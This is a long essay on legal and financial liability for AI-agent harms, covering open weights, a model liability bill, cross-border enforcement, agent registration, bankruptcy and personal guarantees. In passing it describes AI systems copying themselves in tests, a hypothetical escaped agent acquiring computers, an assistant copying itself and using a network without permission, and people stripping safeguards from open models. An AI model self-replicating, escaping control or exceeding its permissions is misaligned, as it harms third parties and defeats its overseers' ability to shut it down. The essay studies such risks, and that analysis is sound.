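An animal can be in only one place, so it makes sense to look for its last keeper, but a developer can lose control of one copy of a model and still hold the original. Pythons and boars multiply too, but they need months to breed and their young spread slowly. An agent with stolen passwords could copy itself to servers in several countries within an hour, and each copy might soon have a different keeper.

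Animals also take few instructions. Mulheron describes a police dog that slipped its collar and bit an officer instead of the suspect. One of the appeal judges thought the strict rule didn't apply, because readiness to respond to training is a normal characteristic of German shepherds. AI agents respond to far more detailed instructions, which may come from the developer, the customer or a stranger who hides a command in an email. Under the 1971 Act, an animal's owner and the person in possession of it can both be liable as keepers, but that doesn't settle how much of the blame belongs to the person who gave the order.

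For a guarantor, the greatest difference between an animal and an AI agent is the size of the loss. Britain requires keepers of listed dangerous animals to hold a licence and liability insurance, according to Mulheron, and insurers can offer the cover because a tiger will probably hurt only a few people before someone catches or shoots it. An AI agent could disrupt thousands of businesses at once. Many would lose income without suffering injury or property damage, and they could not recover that loss under the Restatement (Third) or the usual reading of the 1971 Act. If a court extended strict liability to every loss, the freight company would owe far more than it could pay.

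## Who can be made to pay once an AI is copied, altered or abroad?

The freight company couldn't stop its subcontractor's copy of the agent, but it still owed what it had promised. In other cases, a guarantor can still prevent harm but no longer owes anything or no longer has the money to pay.

| What has happened to the AI | Is anyone still liable? | Can the guarantor still prevent harm? | Can victims still collect? |
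|---|---|---|---|
| It runs as copies nobody has counted | Usually, if the promise or the law covers every copy | Only on computers the guarantor controls | Yes, but more victims may share the same money |
| Other people have altered it | Uncertain, because the developer can blame the alteration | Not on copies that other people hold | Yes, if whoever is liable has money |
| It operates where courts won't enforce the judgment | Yes, on paper | Often not, because foreign courts and police may not help | Only from assets in other countries |
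| Nobody can prove which model did the harm | Not in practice | Possibly, but the guarantor may not know it needs to act | No, because there is no defendant |

### Switching off a hosted model

An AI model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to turn a request into an answer. When a developer hosts a model, the weights stay on servers it controls and customers send their requests there. The developer can watch for abuse, cut off a single customer, or shut the model down for everyone. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out.

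The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). OpenAI could ask Hugging Face to remove the file, but that wouldn't delete the copies on other people's computers. It could also publish a safer version, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers of open-weight models can't guarantee that users will adopt an update.

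Hosting isn't complete protection, since someone could steal the weights, and some AI systems have copied themselves in controlled tests. But a copy needs computing power to do anything. Arbel and colleagues compare stored weights to DNA in a test tube. An escaped agent would have to rent, borrow or steal computers before it could hurt anyone, which gives hosting companies a chance to stop it.

Copying can also make a guarantee ambiguous. Arbel and colleagues imagine an assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. If a guarantor had promised up to $1 million "per agent" and every copy caused damage, the guarantor might owe $1 million or $18 million, depending on whether a court counted one agent or 18. A single limit on all claims avoids that dispute.

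### The model bill's rule for altered models

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further (fine-tuning), which can teach it a new skill or remove its safeguards. If the altered model then causes harm, its original developer will probably blame the alteration, and American law has not settled who is liable. The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, could make a business that deploys an AI liable for altering it without authorisation. According to Mondaq, that business could ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer was available and solvent.

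In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a stricter rule in its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for US states. The bill covers only catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. Every frontier developer in the "chain of development" would be liable for the entire loss, without proof of carelessness. The chain includes the company that trained the original model and any frontier developer that later substantially retrained it or published its weights. A developer that paid the victims could then recover part of the money from the others, based on how much each had contributed to the harm.

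Under the bill, a frontier developer that publishes a model's weights would also be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model, or of any model derived from it, for five years after the release.

Suppose Oregon has passed this bill, and an American company called Alder publishes the weights of a frontier model in January 2027. Three others then alter it:

- a startup in Texas trains the model to run factory equipment
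- Merbau, a frontier developer in Singapore, retrains the startup's version heavily and publishes the result in January 2028
- a student in Singapore strips out the remaining safeguards and posts that version online

In 2029 an agent running the student's version destroys machinery worth $2 billion at factories in Oregon.

Alder would be liable for the full $2 billion if the harm was reasonably foreseeable. It would struggle to argue that the student's changes were unforeseeable, because the *International AI Safety Report 2025* had already described many open-weight models that people had altered to disable safeguards or perform harmful tasks. Merbau would be liable for the same $2 billion, although the victims couldn't collect it twice. The startup and the student would owe nothing under the bill, which counts a company as a frontier developer only if it has carried out a training run of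 more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The victims could still sue the student for negligence, but the student probably couldn't pay $2 billion in damages.

The victims would probably sue Alder, which is nearby and rich. If the court put Merbau's share at 60 per cent, Alder would have to pay everything and then try to recover $1.2 billion in Singapore. The bill therefore makes Alder something like a guarantor for everyone who alters its model, including people it has never heard of, and gives it recourse only against other frontier developers.

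If the agent caused the harm in June 2032 instead, Alder's five years would have run out, but Merbau would still have seven months left. Alder might still be liable under the bill's general rule, which makes frontier developers liable for "all catastrophic harm" that a frontier model causes, with no time limit. The chain of development expressly includes companies that release weights. Alder would reply that the five-year limit would be pointless if the general rule applied anyway. That seems the better reading, but a state adopting the bill should make this clear in the text. New Hampshire's rule on escaped boar has no comparable time limit.

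### Should the original developer pay for other people's changes?

The best reason to hold Alder liable is that it alone chose to publish the weights. Before release, it could have hired people to try to strip out the safeguards, and kept the model on its own servers if they succeeded. After release, nobody could confine it there. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies should answer for misuse of their systems, just as nuclear operators remain liable for harm by outsiders if they fail to provide adequate security. The comparison fits a developer whose poor security lets someone steal its weights better than one that gives them away, but it would be odd to treat the careless developer more harshly than the one that published on purpose.

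The Institute for Law & AI has also recommended that Congress adopt joint and several liability, along with obligations that depend on whether a harm can be contained. An open-weight release would presumably carry the heaviest obligations.

But Alder can't supervise people it doesn't know. It can't inspect Merbau's training or refuse the student permission, and it earns nothing from either to pay for insurance. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists what the public would lose if developers stopped publishing weights, including private use on people's own computers, versions for neglected languages, independent audits, and reproducible research. It still proposes keeping the most capable models closed.

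The model bill exempts universities from liability under it, but this protects less research than it seems to. Few universities could afford to train a frontier model, so their researchers depend on companies to publish one. If Alder keeps its weights private for fear of lawsuits, university researchers won't be able to study them, even though their universities are exempt.

Companies outside a state's reach might also take Alder's place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, as particularly important providers of open-weight models. If American companies stopped publishing theirs and users switched to Chinese models, the risk might be much the same, and victims would find it harder to collect damages. This is a serious objection to a state acting alone, but it is less persuasive against a rule that several large countries adopt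 together.

On balance, the case for holding the developer liable is strong for catastrophes, because the model's release may be the last chance to prevent them. It is weaker for everyday harms such as fraud, where the person who misused the model can often be held liable and the benefits of release count for more.

### Taking a judgment abroad

A court can order a company to pay, but court officials can seize property only in their own country. If the company's money is elsewhere, the victims must ask a court there to enforce the judgment, and that court may refuse.

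About 200 people won a US judgment of more than $15 million against Cape, an English company, over asbestos that its group had supplied to a factory in Texas. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), England's Court of Appeal refused to enforce the judgment because Cape had not been present in the United States and, by staying away from the trial, had not accepted the US court's authority.

Singapore's courts follow a broadly similar rule, so Merbau might do the same if it had no American office. The Oregon victims, or Alder, could still try to seize any bank accounts Merbau had in the United States and any payments American customers owed it. But a company that gives its model away may have no customers there. The victims could sue in Singapore instead, but courts there normally also require that the defendant did wrong under Singapore law, so the bill's strict liability might not help. Courts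 generally refuse to collect another country's fines, so they would not enforce the bill's civil penalties either.

The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 makes court judgments easier to enforce between countries that have joined, including the UK and most of the EU. The United States signed it in 2022, but a signature alone doesn't bind a country. The convention also fits AI accidents badly. If the defendant had no base in the victims' country and never accepted its courts' authority, the victims can generally rely on the convention only for injury, death or damage to physical property, and only if the act that directly caused the harm took place in that country. Merbau did its retraining in Singapore. A port that lost only income, or a company that lost only data, couldn't use that rule wherever the act took place.

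A voluntary guarantor can remove most of this difficulty. The freight company could agree to let the ports sue it in their own countries' courts, and keep some of the money in a bank there. Nobody can make an unwilling foreign developer do this, except perhaps as a condition of selling in the country, and people can download an open-weight model without buying anything.

### Proving which model did it

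In the story about the slow internet connection, the assistant's fix uses a defence contractor's network without permission, and FBI agents arrive three months later. Nobody admits to running "build 3847.20b", an AI agent listed in the records, and some of the other AI agents involved no longer exist. The user, several developers and a network-mapping service might each be responsible, but the investigators can't tell which.

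Open weights make misuse harder to trace. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that developers can't attribute misuse of open-weight models to a source, and that users can remove or bypass labels meant to mark a model's output. Joint liability doesn't solve this problem, because a victim must know which model did the damage before tracing its chain of development.

American courts have occasionally let victims sue without identifying who harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy couldn't prove who had made the pills. The Supreme Court of California allowed claims against several manufacturers, each of which would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could show that it hadn't made the pills. That was reasonably fair because the pills were practically identical. AI models differ,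 and criminals might prefer one with only one per cent of downloads, so its market share could understate the harm it causes.

### Registering agents and the people behind them

Most identification schemes try to solve the problem by linking each agent to a person before it acts. *Law at the Speed of AI* distinguishes an identifier that shows only that an AI agent was involved from a registration that also names whoever is answerable for it, which is what a victim needs to know.

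*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes an identifier for AI agents. It would combine a digital fingerprint of the agent's program with the agent's security settings and its user's ID, so an altered program should no longer match the identifier. The system would confirm that the user had passed an identity check without revealing who the user was. That protects privacy, but a victim would need someone with the power to identify the user.

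Estonia's government wants to give AI agents official ID codes. In June 2026 the prime minister, Kristen Michal, said the codes should make clear "who is ultimately responsible" (ERR News, *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*, 2026). By October the government had narrowed the plan so that, at first, only individuals could register an agent, and only one each, so the freight company couldn't have used it. Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital state, warned that the draft could be dangerous because registration doesn't make an agent secure without strong authentication (Daily Baltic, *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous*, 2026). The cabinet approved a bill on 12 November (Teige, *Estonia's Code for AI*, 2026).

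In July 2026, US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act. It would require large online platforms to give access to shopping agents and similar tools once the companies providing them had registered with the Federal Trade Commission. An earlier draft would have made providers link every agent to its human operator's identity, according to CyberScoop. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill doesn't specify who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation. In September, two House members proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act to establish national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents on government and corporate networks (IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026)).

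Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, since people who expect to be sued have reason to stay anonymous. They would require businesses to check an agent's credentials before dealing with it, much as banks check their customers, and might make a business that skipped the check share liability for the harm. A public register could also show what each agent may do, such as spend up to $10,000, so that a port could reject an instruction that exceeded the agent's authority.

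Such a rule would make it hard for an unregistered agent to buy computing power or sign a contract, but it would do much less to stop one that breaks into computer systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a well-known company that later admitted the attack, so a register would have added little to what the victims eventually learned.

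## What happens when the harm is larger than the guarantor's assets?

Even when a court knows which company should pay, the company may not have enough money. Economists call such a person or company judgment-proof. Like the freight company, it has no financial reason to prevent losses beyond what it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects the precautions a judgment-proof party takes.

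### Why poorer companies take fewer precautions

Imagine a developer running an AI system that might cause one enormous accident this year. Let H be the harm, A the developer's assets and x its spending on safety, all in billions of dollars. The chance of the accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If the accident happens, the developer pays H if it can, and otherwise hands over A. In a simplified version of Shavell's model, it chooses x to minimise

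x + p(x) × (the smaller of H and A).

For society as a whole, the best choice minimises x + p(x) × H, because the victims bear whatever the developer doesn't pay.

An invented example shows how far apart the two choices can be. Let H be 1,000 and p(x) be 0.01e^(−x), with H and x in billions of dollars. With no safety spending the risk is 1 per cent, and every $0.69 billion spent halves it. Spending is worthwhile until another dollar on safety reduces expected harm by only a dollar. That happens when 10e^(−x) = 1, so the best x is ln 10, or about $2.3 billion, which leaves a risk of 0.1 per cent.

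If a developer has less than a trillion dollars, its assets, A, replace H in the same calculation, which gives x = ln(A/100). If A is 100 or less, even the first dollar of safety spending saves the developer no more than a dollar, so it spends nothing on safety.

| Developer's assets | Safety spending | Risk of the accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 billion | $2.30 billion | 0.1% | $1 billion | $3.30 billion |
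| $500 billion | $1.61 billion | 0.2% | $2 billion | $3.61 billion |
| $200 billion | $0.69 billion | 0.5% | $5 billion | $5.69 billion |
| $100 billion or less | Nothing | 1% | $10 billion | $10 billion |

The developer with $200 billion can expect to save money by spending less than the best amount on safety. Raising its spending to that amount would cost it another $1.6 billion and cut its own expected payments by only $0.8 billion. The extra spending would also cut the expected harm by $4 billion, but most of that benefit would go to other people.

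Limited assets can also lead a company to run a system that shouldn't be run because it costs society more than it earns. If this one earns $3 billion a year, it still costs society $3.3 billion, even with the best precautions. But the developer with $200 billion in assets expects to spend only $1.7 billion on safety and damages together, so it runs the system. Shavell's own example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

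The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts treated $2.3 billion of safety spending as reasonable care, a developer with $400 billion would spend it, since spending less would cost it about $2.4 billion once expected damages were included. The developer with $200 billion would still prefer to spend less. An indemnity like the freight company's gives victims a more certain claim but removes this extra reason to be careful, because the guarantor must pay even if it was careful. The advantage of a negligence rule depends on courts knowing how much care is enough, which is difficult with a new technology.

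Insurance could cover the shortfall, but companies that couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause have little reason to buy it. If someone with $30,000 in assets insured against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would cover losses that victims would otherwise bear. Governments can require insurance or a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) argues that either rule can improve safety but may also shut out small firms whose work is worth having. Compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful if the insurer can observe their precautions, and less careful if it can't.

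### When a company fears for its future

Shavell's model counts only what a company owns today. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric point out that a bankrupt company's owners also lose its future profits. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the prospect of that loss can make a company more or less careful, depending on what is most likely to bankrupt it.

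If a developer has $200 billion in assets and future profits worth $1,300 billion today, and no investor would rescue it after a trillion-dollar accident, such an accident would cost its owners $1,500 billion. If nothing else could ruin the company, it would spend $2.7 billion on safety, which is more than the optimal amount.

But safety spending may also slow a company down. If each $1 billion spent on safety adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that a rival puts the developer out of business, that $1 billion costs its owners $2.5 billion, and the developer spends only $1.8 billion. If each $1 billion adds a full percentage point, the developer spends nothing, whereas Shavell's model predicts $0.69 billion for a company with the same assets. A valuable future therefore makes owners more afraid of both accidents and falling behind.

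Evans and Gilpatric had pollution in mind, where safety costs money and attracts no customers. Trout doubts that this holds for accidents that hurt a company's own customers, because a safer product may sell better. A business will pay more for an agent that doesn't delete its files, but it may not care much whether the agent could attack strangers.

Trout describes another complication, which the economist T. Randolph Beard identified. A company that goes bankrupt loses whatever it saved by skimping on safety, so precautions cost it slightly less than they seem to. In the example above, this discount is at most 1 per cent because the accident is so unlikely.

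Studies of pollution suggest that financial trouble makes companies less careful. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, followed about 350 American firms that later went bankrupt. As they approached bankruptcy, their rate of releasing water pollutants beyond permitted limits rose by 50 per cent. After they filed, compliance returned to its earlier level. Filing lets a firm pause payments on old debts but doesn't add to its assets, so a shortage of cash may explain the pattern better than a shortage of assets. Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, also found that firms had more spills when they had less cash coming in. Most of these incidents were presumably ordinary accidents, so the findings are only indirect evidence about how a company would treat a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe.

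### Could the leading AI developers pay?

In December 2025 Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, asked whether frontier developers could survive an unexpected bill of $20 billion, about the most cover that insurers would sell to any one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Trout thought the bill could plausibly bankrupt many of the startups, including Anthropic, though Anthropic seemed the most likely of them to raise more money. It was unclear whether OpenAI could survive the bill.

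Anthropic now passes this test easily. At the end of September 2026 it had $146.6 billion available, including cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). On 20 November it announced that it had completed its stock market listing (Anthropic, 2026), which together with a private sale of shares raised $119.5 billion before expenses (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). If all of that went to the company, it could draw on about $266 billion, less whatever it has spent since September.

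| Size of the loss | Share that $266 billion would cover |
|---|---|
| $20 billion, Trout's test | All of it |
| $125 billion, the estimated cost of Hurricane Katrina | All of it |
| $1 trillion, the accident in the example | 27% |
| $16 trillion, the estimated cost of Covid-19 to the United States | Less than 2% |

The hurricane and pandemic figures come from *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025), which argues that no single AI company could pay for a sufficiently large catastrophe. Friedman chose the pandemic because an AI system might help someone release a worse virus. Trout and Friedman reach different conclusions mainly because they consider harms of very different sizes.

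Anthropic's losses are less alarming than they look, because most of the $23.3 billion it lost in the third quarter was an accounting charge for notes that convert into shares, which had become more valuable. Its operating loss was $567 million, on revenue of $17 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives the same explanation for an $80 billion loss in the first half of the year.

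Anthropic's spending commitments are a more serious concern. The company has promised to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Spread evenly over 20 years, that would be about $45 billion a year, compared with current revenue of about $68 billion a year. The $895 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

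Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, expects Anthropic to meet these commitments easily if revenue keeps growing exponentially, and to struggle if demand levels off. Poor profits would then become the main threat to its survival, which is when Evans and Gilpatric expect a company to cut back on safety. Anthropic could therefore have enough money to compensate the victims of a large accident this year but too little for safety in 2029.

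Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it listed (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Victims couldn't collect most of that, because it reflects profits the company hasn't made yet. Anthropic could sell more shares to pay a judgment, but their price would probably collapse after a catastrophe. The same is true of OpenAI, whose most recent valuation target was $1.25 trillion. OpenAI is still private and doesn't publish full accounts, so outsiders can't easily tell how much it could pay.

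Trout doubts that a shortage of assets is the main reason AI companies might be careless, and thinks competition and overconfidence matter more. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. This is persuasive for a $20 billion accident, which the largest companies can already afford, but less so for a trillion-dollar one. In the worked example, a company with $266 billion that cared only about losing its assets would leave the risk at almost four times the ideal level.

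### Where victims stand in a bankruptcy

If a developer goes bankrupt in the United States, other creditors are paid before the people its AI has harmed. Lenders with a claim on particular property, such as a data centre, take the value of that property. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, then certain wages and taxes. Most accident victims come after that, in the same group as unpaid suppliers and ordinary bondholders, and everyone in the group receives the same share of what they are owed. Shareholders come last. Congress has given priority to a few kinds of victims, including people injured by drunk drivers, but not to people harmed by AI.

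A developer's other debts can greatly reduce what victims recover. Suppose a developer has $200 billion left after an accident that caused $1 trillion of harm. A bank has a mortgage over $50 billion of those assets, and suppliers claim $300 billion for contracts that the developer can no longer honour. The bank takes its $50 billion, which leaves $150 billion for the victims and suppliers, whose claims total $1.3 trillion. The victims get about 12 cents on the dollar before legal costs, compared with 20 cents if they had been the only creditors.

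Anthropic's suppliers probably couldn't claim anything close to $895 billion. A supplier that loses one customer has to subtract from its claim what it can earn from another, and American law limits some claims for unpaid future rent. But if the accident frightened customers away from AI in general, computing power would be harder to resell and the suppliers' claims would be larger.

Some of the equipment a developer uses may also belong to someone else. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a separate company that bought Google's chips, leases them to Anthropic and owes about $35 billion. Broadcom, a chipmaker, has guaranteed $29 billion of that debt. People harmed by Anthropic's AI couldn't normally seize those chips, and Broadcom's guarantee protects the lenders. The lenders could ask for a guarantee before they lent the money, but a stranger whose computer an AI agent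 breaks into has no chance to ask for one beforehand.

A developer can deliberately reduce what victims could collect. It could borrow against everything it owns and pay the cash to its shareholders, and its lenders would then be repaid before any future victims. A law that put victims ahead of lenders would make this harder and give lenders a reason to check a developer's safety before lending.

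Some evidence suggests that lenders respond to such rules. In 2008 an American court decision involving Apex Oil made it harder for firms to escape some clean-up duties through bankruptcy, which left less money for their creditors. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) found that the affected firms' bonds lost value and their loans became more expensive. Lenders to firms near bankruptcy also had a new reason to press for lower emissions. A rule that put victims ahead of suppliers could be especially useful for AI, because developers owe much of their future spending to cloud companies. Those companies run many of the computers that a dangerous agent would need, and the rule would give them a financial reason to help switch it off.

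### What a parent company's guarantee changes

Trout counted Alphabet's hundreds of billions on the assumption that victims could reach them. Victims might not be able to if a subsidiary had developed and run the AI, because limited liability protects a parent company just as it would protect the owners of an A-corp. A parent that ran the dangerous work itself can be liable for its own carelessness, but one that only owned the shares and appointed the directors usually owes nothing.

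A parent company can give up its limited liability by guaranteeing what its subsidiary owes. If the subsidiary has $5 billion and the parent has another $395 billion, the victims of a trillion-dollar accident can recover up to 40 per cent of their losses instead of 0.5 per cent. The guarantee should also prevent some accidents if the parent controls the subsidiary's safety budget. In the worked example, the group would spend nothing on safety with $5 billion at stake, but with $400 billion at stake it would spend about $1.4 billion and cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.25 per cent.

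The wording matters a great deal, as Johnson & Johnson's attempts to settle claims over its talcum powder showed. In 2021 it moved tens of thousands of claims that the powder caused cancer into a new subsidiary called LTL, which promptly filed for bankruptcy. Johnson & Johnson had agreed to fund LTL's liabilities up to the value of the group's consumer business, about $60 billion. In 2023 a federal appeals court dismissed the bankruptcy because, as the law firm Cadwalader explains, a company must be in financial distress to use the process. LTL wasn't in distress, largely because its parent had promised so much money.

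LTL and Johnson & Johnson then replaced the promise with a weaker one, and LTL filed for bankruptcy again. A judge dismissed that case too. The claimants could not block the change to the promise because Johnson & Johnson had made it to LTL rather than to them. An AI developer's parent company should therefore make its guarantee directly to victims or to a regulator, and agree not to cancel it without their consent.

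A parent company's guarantee is also worth less if the parent owns little besides the AI business, because a catastrophe would destroy most of its wealth when victims needed it. Victims would do better with a guarantee from a parent that earns most of its money elsewhere.

### If nobody survives to collect

No guarantee can compensate anyone for human extinction, because there would be nobody left to pay or receive the money. Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and adds that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5 per cent.

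The threat of paying damages does little to prevent extinction either. If the accident in the worked example killed everyone, and society valued each life at only $1 million, the harm would be $8 quadrillion. Preventing it would justify $11.3 billion of safety spending, enough to cut the risk to one in eight million. A company whose owners had $1.5 trillion to lose would spend only $2.7 billion, leaving a risk of one in 1,500. The prospect of their own deaths also gives the owners a strong reason to be careful, but they had that reason before anyone signed a guarantee, and it doesn't make them weigh eight billion other lives as heavily as their own.

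Payments can still help if they are made before a catastrophe that would kill everyone. A government could charge developers for the risks they take, and some reformers want courts to award extra damages for near misses. Trout also expects precautions against smaller catastrophes to reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the same failures could cause both. A developer that can shut down every copy of an agent within minutes is better protected against a $20 billion accident and perhaps against a much worse one. The guarantee would then be useful for the precautions it had paid for, even though nobody could collect on it after an extinction.

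### The government's free guarantee

If a catastrophe does more damage than the developer and its insurers can pay for but leaves most people alive, the government will probably pay for much of it. Trout argues that governments can't credibly promise to leave disaster victims without help, or to let an industry fail when the economy depends on it. In effect, governments guarantee frontier developers without a formal agreement, and usually without charging them.

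In the worked example, the developer with $200 billion leaves a 0.5 per cent risk of an accident that would cost $800 billion more than it could pay. A private guarantor would need at least $4 billion a year to cover that gap. If the government charged a premium that fell as the developer became safer, the developer would in effect face the whole trillion-dollar loss and would spend the ideal $2.3 billion on safety. But governments find such premiums hard to set. Trout points to pricing problems in America's national flood insurance programme, and to a federal terrorism insurance programme that does not try to match its charges to the risk.

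Who receives the help also matters. If the government compensates victims but lets the owners lose everything, the owners have as much reason to be careful as before. Rescuing the company is more dangerous because it weakens that reason. The owners with $1,500 billion at stake would have spent $2.7 billion on safety. If they thought there was an even chance that the government would save their investment, they would spend only $2 billion, which is below the best level.

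The government can also help a developer indirectly, by containing the damage at public expense or by offering cheap loans and contracts afterwards. The companies responsible for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill relied on the government's emergency services and money, though the government seems to have recovered most of what it spent.

Developers can't be sure the government would rescue them. Public anger after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 led to much stricter regulation of the American nuclear industry, and an AI accident might do the same to AI developers. Anthropic has particular reason to doubt it would be rescued, because the Department of War has designated it a national security risk and the two are in court over the designation. A government that considered a developer's models indispensable could also nationalise the company, which would keep the models running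 without necessarily saving the shareholders.

Even the government would struggle with the largest losses. A catastrophe as costly as the COVID-19 pandemic would come to about $47,000 for every person in the United States. The government could compensate the victims only by taxing or borrowing, so many of them would pay for part of their own compensation.

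## What does a named person add that a company's money does not?

Suppose the founder of a frontier AI developer has $5 billion outside the company and personally guarantees to pay for any harm its AI causes. If an accident causes $1 trillion of harm, all of that money would add half a cent for each dollar the victims lost. Most founders would add less, because their wealth is mainly in shares that the same accident would make almost worthless. The guarantee could still be useful if it changed how she ran the company, or if it gave victims a person who had to answer to them.

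### What limited liability protects

Shareholders can normally lose no more than what they paid for their shares, however much harm the company does. Victims who want more can ask a court to "pierce the corporate veil", which means treating the company's debts as its owners' debts. Courts do this mainly when owners have mixed the company's money with their own or used the company to deceive people. In a 1991 study of about 1,600 American cases, the law professor Robert Thompson found that courts pierced the veil in about 40 per cent, but never for a company with publicly traded shares.

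Keeping a company poor is usually not enough to make its owner personally liable for the harm it causes. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a New York taxi alleged that Carlton ran his fleet through ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum $10,000 of insurance. New York's highest court held that this arrangement alone didn't make Carlton personally liable.

However, limited liability doesn't protect a company's owners from liability for their own wrongdoing. A director who orders engineers to switch off an alarm can be liable, alongside the company, for the resulting injuries.

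The law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued in 1991 that shareholders should lose limited liability when a company injures strangers. Unlike a lender, a pedestrian can't bargain with a taxi company before one of its taxis hits him. Under their proposal, shareholders would owe the unpaid damages in proportion to their shares. Suppose investors value a developer at $1.5 trillion, and it can pay only $266 billion towards a trillion-dollar accident. A saver with $15,000 of its shares would lose that investment and owe another $7,340.

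Shareholder liability on this scale could add hundreds of billions of dollars to what victims receive, which no founder's guarantee could do. Collecting the money would be difficult because a listed company may have millions of shareholders in dozens of countries. Joseph Grundfest, another law professor, objected in 1992 that investors beyond the reach of American courts would buy the riskiest shares. The effect on safety is also doubtful, since someone with $15,000 of shares can't inspect an AI model or delay its release. Personal liability seems more likely to prevent accidents when the person who would pay also makes the decisions, as many bankers once did.

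### Bankers with more to lose

In nineteenth-century New England, a banker's wedding date could affect how much he would lose if his bank failed. Under the older law, most of a wife's money became her husband's, so his creditors could take it. New laws protected the wife's property, but only in later marriages. A banker who married before the change therefore risked most of his wife's money as well as his own.

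Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, used this difference to study banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after a change in the law borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most, presumably those with rich wives. Bankers who married later may also have been younger and bolder, which could explain some of the results, but youth alone wouldn't produce that pattern.

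Shareholders in most American banks of the time also had "double liability". If a bank failed, the owner of a share with a face value of $100 could lose the share and owe the bank's creditors up to $100 more. A few states didn't require this for the banks they regulated. *Shareholder liability and bank failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 banks of similar size in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Banks whose shareholders had ordinary limited liability had a 29 per cent higher rate of distress, which included closing temporarily or permanently, selling to another bank, and raising emergency capital.

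In a shorter account with the same title, Aldunate (2021) reports that the banks with limited liability were 69 per cent more likely to be taken over and 20 per cent more likely to close for good. The extra payment fell due only after a bank had failed, so the money itself couldn't have kept the bank open. Aldunate suspects that the rule worked mainly through directors and managers, who usually owned many shares.

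*Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (Anderson, Barth and Choi, 2018) suggests that double liability may have reassured depositors without making banks more cautious. State-regulated banks had double liability in New York but not in New Jersey, while nationally regulated banks had it in both. The study compared the gap between state and national banks in New York with the same gap in New Jersey. It found no sign that double liability had made banks hold more cash or capital from 1925 to 1929. Once the Depression began, banks without it lost an extra 2.75 percentage points of their deposits every six months.

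Double liability may therefore have kept some banks open by reassuring depositors rather than by making bankers careful. Depositors who expect shareholders to repay them have less reason to watch the bank, and Anderson and colleagues think this could cancel out the shareholders' extra caution. The studies don't directly contradict each other, because Aldunate also found no difference in cash or borrowing just before the Depression. Bankers with more to lose could still have made safer loans, which those two measures wouldn't reveal.

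The New England study is the best evidence for a personal guarantee because it isolates what managers themselves stood to lose. A guarantee can make depositors less watchful, but this problem is smaller for AI, since the strangers whom an agent harms have no deposits to withdraw and couldn't have disciplined the developer anyway. Customers and regulators might still become less watchful if they saw a famous name on a guarantee.

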